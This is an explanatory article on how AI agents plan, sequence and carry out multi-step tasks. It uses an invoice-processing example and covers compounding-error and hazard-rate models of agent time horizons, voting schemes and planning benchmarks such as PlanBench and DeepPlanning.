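# AI systems that plan, sequence and carry out tasks: capabilities, measurement and effects on society

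## What planning, sequencing and execution are, and how they differ from producing text

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and runs in a loop, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text. On its own, an LLM produces only text. Tools turn that text into actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or moving money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) dates the rapid rise in agents' capabilities to late 2024, most visibly in software engineering. It attributes much of the rise to training that rewards models for multi-step work whose results a program can check.

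### One invoice

Suppose a furniture supplier invoices a firm for 40 chairs at $150 each, $6,000 in all. Someone at the firm has to read the invoice, check it against the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived (which accountants call a three-way match), resolve any mismatch, get a manager's approval, pay, and record the payment in the ledger. The order is for 40 chairs, but the warehouse kept 36 and sent back four that were damaged.

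A clerk can paste the figures into a text generator and get a polite draft asking the supplier for a $600 credit. But the clerk found the mismatch and will also send the email, wait for the credit note, follow up with the manager and release the money. If the draft names the wrong sum, someone has a chance to notice before the email is sent.

An agent with access to the firm's systems does the whole series. It opens the invoice, looks up the order and the receipt, finds the discrepancy of four chairs, writes to the supplier, enters the credit note when it comes, requests approval, pays $5,400 and updates the ledger. Some firms divide the series among several agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), for example, lists separate agents for capturing invoices, matching them, handling disputes and chasing missing receipts. The series is a business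 process because an organisation repeats it, often across several people and systems.

A plan is a set of steps chosen in advance to reach a goal. Sequencing arranges the steps so that each one has what it needs before it starts. The agent needs both the order and the warehouse record before it can do the match, but it can fetch either first. Payment must wait for approval. Autonomous execution means carrying out the steps and handling surprises without a person directing each one. Any of these can fail while the other two succeed.

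*TRACE* (2026) works through a case in which an agent competently executes a bad plan. The agent handles a $45,000 invoice by the firm's written procedure, checking the vendor and matching the order. The outdated procedure treats invoices below $50,000 as routine, but since October 2024 the firm's policy has required the procurement department to review anything above $25,000, so this invoice skips the review. The plan is only partly to blame, because the vendor's record carried a flag for procurement review and the order's procurement approval was still pending, either of which might have led a careful clerk to stop.

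*Anchor* (2026) describes the reverse case, in a test on purchasing software. The agent had worked out that only one customer order should go ahead and that existing stock covered it. It should then have confirmed that order, cancelled the other drafts and stopped. Instead, it created a purchase order, and the run failed six of the test's checks.

An agent can choose the right steps and carry out each one correctly, but still make a mistake by doing them in the wrong order. For example, an agent that makes a payment on Monday and gets the manager's approval on Tuesday has broken the firm's controls, even though it completed both steps.

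### Planning as a formal problem

Computer scientists formulated planning as a mathematical problem half a century before these agents existed. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a program that searches for a sequence of operators to turn a starting model of the world into one where a given goal can be proved true. The program used logical formulas, but a simpler version needs only sets of facts.

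A state *s* is the set of facts that currently hold. Each action has preconditions *P*, facts it adds *A*, and facts it deletes *D*. The action can run only if every fact in *P* is in *s*, and it turns *s* into (*s* − *D*) ∪ *A*. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a list of such actions and a set of goal facts. A solution is a sequence of actions in which each can run in the state that the one before it leaves, and whose final state contains the goal. Two steps of the invoice process look like this:

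| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve invoice | matched, awaiting approval | approved | awaiting approval |
| Pay invoice | approved, unpaid | paid | unpaid |

A planner that starts from {matched, awaiting approval, unpaid} with the goal {paid} cannot pay first, because "approved" is not yet in the state. Approving gives {matched, approved, unpaid}, and paying then gives {matched, approved, paid}. The planner cannot pay again, because the first payment deleted "unpaid". The preconditions determine the order of the steps, so a planner with the right preconditions does not have to work out the sequence separately.

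A limitation of this form is that it assumes the planner knows the state and each action has the effects in its description. *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* distinguishes planning, which is deciding what actions to perform, from acting, which is deciding how to perform them. Planning models predict what an action will do but leave out how to do it. Nau adds in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting* that an actor in an unpredictable setting cannot plan everything in advance, so its plans stay abstract and partial until the actor needs more detail.

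In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those assumptions don't hold. They gave fifteen small models with freely downloadable weights a set of office and technical tasks, including a three-way match of six invoices. Ten models completed the match when the information was correct from the start. Six of those ten failed when a correction to one goods receipt arrived during the task. Each model had only one run per condition, so chance may explain part of the drop, though no model failed the first version and completed the second.

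In twelve of the tasks, the researchers also made the first important operation, such as posting an invoice, return an ambiguous reply like "submitted". The operation had taken effect in about half of the runs. Retrying without checking could post the invoice twice, and continuing without checking could leave it unposted, so the safe course is to check whether it was posted. In 235 of 310 runs, the agent neither successfully checked nor successfully retried. The operation had not taken effect in 116 of those runs, and all 116 failed. These models are far from the strongest, so the rates don't show how frontier models would perform, but any agent has to deal with differences between the effect its plan predicts and the actual effect.

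### The agent loop

The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how it works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. With the invoice in place of code, the loop runs as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the permissions in force and the user's request.
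2. The model reads the prompt and produces text. This is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a lookup of the purchase order.
3. The scaffold carries out the call.
4. The scaffold adds the result, the observation, to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message and no further tool call.

Step 2 is ordinary text generation. The same model may draft an email or pay a supplier, depending on whether software is set up to act on what it writes. In step 5, the loop stops when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the job is done. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the agent submitted its work as finished in 214 of the 235 runs without a successful check or retry.

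A model keeps nothing from one query to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of model and scaffold. Zhu and colleagues found that one model completed no tasks, and in 64 of its 72 runs the immediate reason was that it had written its tool calls in a format the serving software could not read. A test score reflects both the model and the scaffold, so a better scaffold can raise the score with no change to the model.

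Plans in this loop are text. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and revising a plan. Some agents commit to a full plan first, while others choose one step, observe the result, and then choose the next. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of some 1,500 papers, report that plans written before the agent interacts with its environment routinely break constraints that become apparent only during execution. But in one experiment they review, on well-defined data tasks, writing a full plan and revising it when needed was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used between a third and half as much text. The predictability of the setting probably matters more than how sophisticated the planning method is.

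Chen and colleagues also separate three properties that people often run together. The number of steps belongs to the task. The amount of text a model can take in at once, its context window, belongs to the model. Lasting memory, meaning information that survives into later steps or sessions, belongs to the whole system. One invoice under a 300-page contract has few steps and a lot of text. Two thousand short invoices make many steps with little text in each. Remembering next month that this supplier bills freight separately is a matter of memory, however short the job. (The time horizon, a common measure of agents, is something else again: it expresses the length of a task in human working time.)

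Scaffolds can keep a long task going within a short context. When the prompt in Codex grows past a threshold, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version and continues the loop, which risks losing a detail that a later step needs. *Memorix* (2026) describes several ways to provide lasting memory. The scaffold loads files of standing rules in full before the loop starts, the agent opens other files as it works, and some systems search an outside store for passages similar to what the agent is working on.

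### From scripts to agents

Firms have tried to automate tasks like invoice processing for decades, and the methods differ most in how they handle exceptions. The oldest method is the script, a fixed list of commands. Programmers write responses to errors they can foresee, such as a missing file or a lost connection, but an unforeseen error usually halts the script.

Workflow software came into wide use in the 1990s. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (2025) says the early systems mainly managed and coordinated work. When an invoice does not match, for example, workflow software puts it in a person's queue. The process researcher Wil van der Aalst recounts that the goal in the mid-nineties was "straight through processing", with no manual intervention, and that many projects failed. The next approach relied on idealised process diagrams, which often missed the real problems.

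Robotic process automation (RPA) operates a firm's existing software through its screens, without changing the software, by replaying clicks and keystrokes according to rules. The bot can handle only the exceptions its rules cover, and a person has to deal with the rest. According to *SHIELDA* (2025), a moved button or a renamed form field is enough to make the bot fail. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) reports an interview with a manager at a large firm that tried RPA on a single invoice workflow. Getting it running took more than twelve months, $250,000 in vendor and consultant fees and three full-time staff. Five people with the bot then did work that had taken twenty. Only about half of the other workflows the firm wanted to automate looked feasible.

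*ProAgent* (2023) proposed using LLMs in this kind of automation and called the approach "agentic process automation". In the case of the four missing chairs, an agent can read the warehouse's note, find the return slip and write to the supplier, even though nobody wrote a rule for returned chairs. It can also guess wrong and carry on, which people are less likely to notice than a script that has halted.

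Rule-based automation still has the advantage over LLM agents when nothing unusual happens. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) had a robotic process automation (RPA) bot and an LLM agent each copy data from four invoices on a website ten times. The bot took 20 seconds and never failed, while the agent took 203 seconds and succeeded six times. The bot took about four hours to set up and the agent 15 minutes, although half of the bot's setup time went on reading documentation and fixing a formatting error. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, where a bot and an agent fetched medical reports from a laboratory's web portal. The bot took 16 seconds per patient, cost 3 cents per report and was 98.9% accurate. The agent took 207 seconds, cost 19 cents and was 96.5% accurate.

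The first of these agents ran on a model from May 2025 and the second on a small, cheap one, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed since. The gap in speed should last longer, because a bot that replays clicks does not have to call a model before each one. Many firms can use both approaches together. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that established RPA and workflow platforms now include blocks that call an agent for steps such as drafting a reply to a customer or routing a message to the right person, while the fixed workflow handles the rest.

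### Use, permissions and institutions

Chess programs and self-driving cars also act in loops. LLM agents differ in being general-purpose, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, though their abilities are uneven across domains. The same system can in principle handle both invoices and software, so a change in its abilities affects many occupations at once.

Whether it does reach them depends on much more than the model. The firm with the invoice bot had cut the staff on one workflow by three quarters, but it chose not to extend RPA to others because installing it had been so painful. Two employees watched the bot continuously because a wrongly processed invoice could cost the firm tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that is quicker to set up reduces the installation work but not the need for monitoring.

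Permissions matter as much, because an agent that can only read the ledger cannot pay the wrong supplier, however badly it reasons. Bolin notes that Codex's built-in sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and that tools users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Somebody at each firm decides which tools to connect. Institutions then decide whether a second person must approve payments, whether an auditor can reconstruct what happened, and who bears the loss if the supplier keeps the extra $600.

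No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Researchers can calculate how small errors accumulate over many steps, but only under assumptions that real work may not meet. Laboratory tests compare models on the same tasks, usually in simplified settings. Tests built from paid work are closer to the job but mostly leave out colleagues, customers and consequences. Trials in which an agent runs a shop or trades include these, though they cover only one or a few cases at a time. Usage records show what companies delegate to agents, but the companies that publish them often sell the agents. Experiments in firms can isolate an effect on output. Labour statistics cover whole economies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes employment. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen but rarely show how often, since nobody counts the uneventful runs.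 Forecasts look furthest ahead and are the hardest to check in time to be useful.

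## Theory of long tasks: how errors accumulate and how they are repaired

Handling the furniture firm's invoice takes about ten steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets all ten right only about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

The same calculation works for any length. Suppose each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody can repair an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to a target success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent completes at that rate:

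*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

For small per-step error rates, the number of steps a system can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes AI progress look slower than it is. Tests made of short questions measure something like *p*, so a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible even though it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, an agent needs per-step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, but each doubles the task length. In 2023 the AI researcher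 Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to reach a gloomier view, in slides that include one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula supports either view, depending on whether one expects *p* to keep rising.

### Per-step accuracy is not constant

Sinha and colleagues then tested the formula's assumptions on a task so simple that bad planning could not explain a failure. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the chance that the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

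Accuracy fell as the task went on, either because the text the model was reading grew longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers, making all of them correct or a chosen share of them wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting value even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this further fall self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that training teaches a model to predict likely text, and after a string of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse when some were wrong.

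Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, were mostly unaffected by earlier errors. The accuracy of the Qwen3 versions did not drop even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Among models from 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If errors were independent, this would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude.

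Longer tasks can still reduce a reasoning model's accuracy in other ways. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two small reasoning models chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 of the long one. A follow-up traced most of the loss to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little of it to the request for more answers. For the second model, the lists accounted for about half of the loss.

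So the per-step accuracy *p* depends on the number of steps *n*. Measuring *p* on short tasks and extrapolating with *p*ⁿ will probably overestimate how well an unaided model does on long ones.

### Repair

The formula is also too pessimistic because it assumes that a task fails at the first error. People make mistakes and still finish long jobs because they notice most of them. If 1% of an agent's steps go wrong, but it catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, the same as that of an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and fixes none. The length of task it can complete half the time then grows from 69 steps to 693.

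Nine in ten is hard to achieve, though. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning. A failed software test or a ledger that doesn't balance is more useful because it gives the agent information from outside its own reasoning. An email sent to the wrong person provides no such information until somebody replies.

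An agent can't repair some errors even when it notices them. In the planning notation of the previous section, paying an invoice deletes the fact "unpaid", and no action on the list restores it. The firm can ask for its money back, but the outcome depends on the supplier. An agent that sends someone a confidential price by mistake can send a correction, but it can't make the recipient forget the price.

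For such steps, only a check made beforehand helps. If nine of the ten invoice steps are repairable, with an effective error rate of 0.1% each, and payment keeps its full 1%, about 1.9% of invoices go wrong, and payment causes more than half of those failures. An extra check is therefore most useful just before payment, when many firms already require a manager's approval. That check also has to catch earlier mistakes. If the agent overlooks the four missing chairs, it can correct the match at no cost until it pays, but after that the firm has lost $600.

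### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count in real work. "Resolve the mismatch" could be one step or five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by measuring tasks in time: the minutes a human would need, whatever the agent's own speed. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each such minute. This chance is called the hazard rate. Success then declines with task length the way a radioactive substance decays, and each agent has a half-life *h*, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon:

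chance of success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks with known human completion times, and found that his curve fitted roughly as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter.

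METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. A constant hazard would then imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. This gap alone does not refute the model, because the 95% interval around METR's 80% estimate ran from 8 to 65 minutes, according to tdko in *tdko's shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. The data were also thin. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original set, and when METR expanded and revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. But other models' 80% horizons also fall short of the prediction. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about a third.

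One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent that has understood the request and found the right files may be past the part where it is most likely to fail. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes, in which the hazard is constant if the shape parameter *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if *k* is higher. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. If *k* were two thirds, GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success would imply one of 25 minutes at 80%, which matches METR's estimate. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong.

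Ord may have conceded too much, because a footnote in his original paper had pointed out that tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and that averaging over them produces the same pattern. For example, suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 36 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The hazard is constant within every task, but the agent's overall 50% horizon is 2 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, almost the same as GPT-5's. The hard tasks account for nearly all the early failures, so the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy ones.

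Tasks differ in how reliably a model completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

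Zhao proves more generally that when an agent's 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help tell these apart. Zhao cites a concurrent analysis of METR's repeated runs that allowed for unequal difficulty and found a rising hazard. That result assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments contradict the equivalent assumption for arithmetic. Unequal difficulty must therefore explain some of GPT-5's shortfall, but nobody has established how the hazard changes within a task.

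The dispute matters most for work that must be reliable. With a constant hazard, GPT-5's original 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well, each doing better on seven models. But Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. METR publishes no 99% figure, since measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A firm therefore can't use these curves to determine how long a job it can hand over with a 1% risk of failure.

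### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of compounding errors in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing.

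Their system treats every move as a separate job:

1. The scaffold gives a fresh copy of the model the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asks for the next move and the position it leads to.
2. It throws away any answer that is very long or badly formatted, since confused answers often look like this.
3. It repeats the question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
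4. It accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next copy.

Starting afresh each time removes the long and possibly faulty history. *LEAD* (2026), which runs single moves of the same puzzle in isolation, describes this as eliminating the build-up of errors through context. Voting deals with the errors that remain. If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes against a single wrong one, it is the first to get *k* votes ahead with probability

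1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

At *p* = 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. Meyerson and colleagues got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

Voting of this kind can protect an irreversible step because it corrects errors before the system acts. For example, a system can compare three readings of a bank account number before making a payment. Voting works best on small pieces of a task, because two long answers rarely match in every detail. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps each copy handles, and Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote brought only marginal gains on long sums.

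The method also needs someone to know in advance how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues put a complete strategy in every prompt, and a short description of where the disks are captures everything that matters about earlier moves. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model can follow a known procedure without making mistakes. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Dividing that work into isolated steps would discard the information it depends on. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results with agents that also vote on how to divide a problem, but only for multiplying large numbers, and they leave open which important tasks are hard to divide.

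### Goals, instructions and shared errors

All these models assume a task with a settled goal and count the errors made in pursuing it. In the earlier example of the $45,000 invoice, an agent that followed an outdated procedure exactly could have 100% per-step accuracy and still skip the required review. Per-step accuracy also doesn't help the firm decide whether to pay the invoice, dispute it or drop the supplier.

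If unclear instructions cause an agent to misunderstand 5% of requests at the start, it can succeed on at most 95% of them, however accurate its later steps are. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because they have clear instructions and success criteria. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Correlated errors weaken voting in the same way. Even in the Tower of Hanoi, a few moves were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than if errors were independent. Discarding such answers reduced the problem. But if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of getting it right to 23%.

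An agent that handles a thousand invoices and makes independent errors on 1% of them would get about ten wrong, scattered among the suppliers. But if it misreads the freight clause in one supplier's contract, it may get all 200 of that supplier's invoices wrong, and a second copy of the same model, checking them against the same contract, may well approve them.

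## Laboratory tests of planning

The agents that solved the million-step Tower of Hanoi were given the strategy in their prompts, but most agents have to find the right steps themselves. Since 2022, researchers have tested this ability mainly on problems where a program can check whether a plan works.

### Blocksworld and the disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of such tests built around problems from planning competitions. The best known is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps: lift yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 also moved red to the table first, which made its plan six steps long. The plan still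 passed, because the checking program carries out each plan step by step and accepts any that reaches the goal without breaking a rule.

The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and none needs more than 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34% of them. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 39 of 50 people solved the one problem they were each given. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved examples brought its score to only 20%.

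The researchers then disguised the problems by changing the names. "Pick up" became "attack", for example, and an empty hand became "harmony". The rules and solutions stayed the same, so the change would not affect a conventional planning program. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems and one of the disguised ones. The new names must have caused the drop, since nothing else had changed. Puzzles are useful because they allow this kind of controlled comparison, which is rarely possible in a real office.

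In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded from such results that LLMs retrieve plans similar to those in their training data rather than working them out. The experiment shows that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could never do more than that. The 50 people saw only the ordinary version, so we don't know how much the disguise would have hurt their performance.

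### Reasoning models against conventional planners

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems in the original test, 52.8% of problems with misleading names and 37.3% of problems with random strings for names. It solved 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers gave 100 problems an impossible goal, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. The model cost $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

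Later models caught up on harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. An updated version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro:

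| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the valid plans were several hundred steps long. The totals don't show how much results varied between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

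Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from training. But recognition does not seem to explain its score, because the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and by the same number in the other four.

Given these results, the general claim that LLMs can't plan is untenable. The original PlanBench problems no longer distinguish much between the leading models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, discussed below, reports an average of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench sets. Conventional planners still use far less computing power, and when they fail they return no plan, whereas a model may return a wrong one. They also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require.

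*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analysed models' answers to eight kinds of planning question and found evidence that planning involves distinct underlying abilities rather than a single one. A model that is good at producing plans may therefore be poor at a related task, such as recognising that no plan exists.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, gave the pessimistic view new support. The researchers tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a game of swapping checkers and a river crossing. In each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond some size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower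 of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the model Claude Opus listed as a co-author. Lawsen objected that a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits. Lawsen also objected that the Apple team had scored the models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote correct ones.

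The objection about the river crossing is plainly right. Output limits explain less of the failure, because the models were already failing with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves. At roughly ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, that list would fit easily within the limit of 64,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models give their moves in small batches, and the models still began to fail at about eight disks. However, the models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

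The remaining collapse looks like the problem of accumulating errors described in the previous section. Meyerson and colleagues avoided that problem with a weaker model by handling each move separately and taking votes. So the Apple results are probably better evidence of how well the models carry out a long procedure in one go than of whether they understood the puzzles.

### Planning with tools and missing information

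In Blocksworld, the model is given every fact at the start, whereas an agent arranging a trip has to find out which trains run, what they cost and whether any seats are left. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of planning with 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The agent looks up information with 9 tools for travel and 15 for shopping. For a travel task, it must then produce a minute-by-minute itinerary with a budget. For a shopping task, it must fill a cart that meets the customer's requirements at the best price. The researchers built the databases so that each task has exactly one best solution, and they score the answers with code.

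GPT-5.2 did best, with an average of 44.6%. It got 54.2% of the shopping carts and 35.0% of the itineraries completely right. Without reasoning, its average was 4.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 was second, at 33.9% with reasoning and 26.3% without.

Only 35% of GPT-5.2's itineraries passed everything, but on average they passed 88.5% of the eight feasibility checks, such as opening hours and correct arithmetic, and 83.3% met all the traveller's personal requirements. Zhang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct pieces into a coherent plan. Their reading of 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 supports this, since the most common problems concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of coupons. But the gap alone is about what unrelated mistakes would produce. If the results were independent, about 31% of itineraries would pass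 everything (0.885^8 × 0.833).

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tried to separate planning from execution. Their 4,209 cases fall into five groups:

- 1,109 ask for a complete plan.
- 900 ask only for the next one to three actions, given what has happened so far.
- 1,500 add irrelevant tools.
- 300 include a broken tool.
- 400 have no solution.

The test covered twelve models. GPT-5 scored highest on complete plans, at 74.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on next actions, at 80.1%. The older GPT-4o scored 57.6% on next actions but only 19.5% on complete plans. Adding irrelevant tools lowered scores far more for complete plans than for next actions. On a matched set of cases, GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4% for complete plans, but only from 85.3% to 78.7% for next actions. A firm that connects an agent to every system it owns may therefore make the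 agent's plans worse.

Many models also failed to refuse impossible tasks. When the researchers removed a necessary tool, GPT-5 refused 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. These scores are less reliable than those from Blocksworld or *DeepPlanning* because another LLM judges the plans. However, the researchers ran some revised plans in two separate simulated environments, where better plans led to better results.

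*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 327 retail tasks without telling it which tools exist. The agent has to search a library of 1,665 tools, and each task needs at least five different tool calls. An agent that has an order number and needs a refund status, for example, can search forwards for tools that accept order numbers or backwards for tools that return refund statuses. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested ten models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.06% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.08% and GPT-5.4 51.90%.

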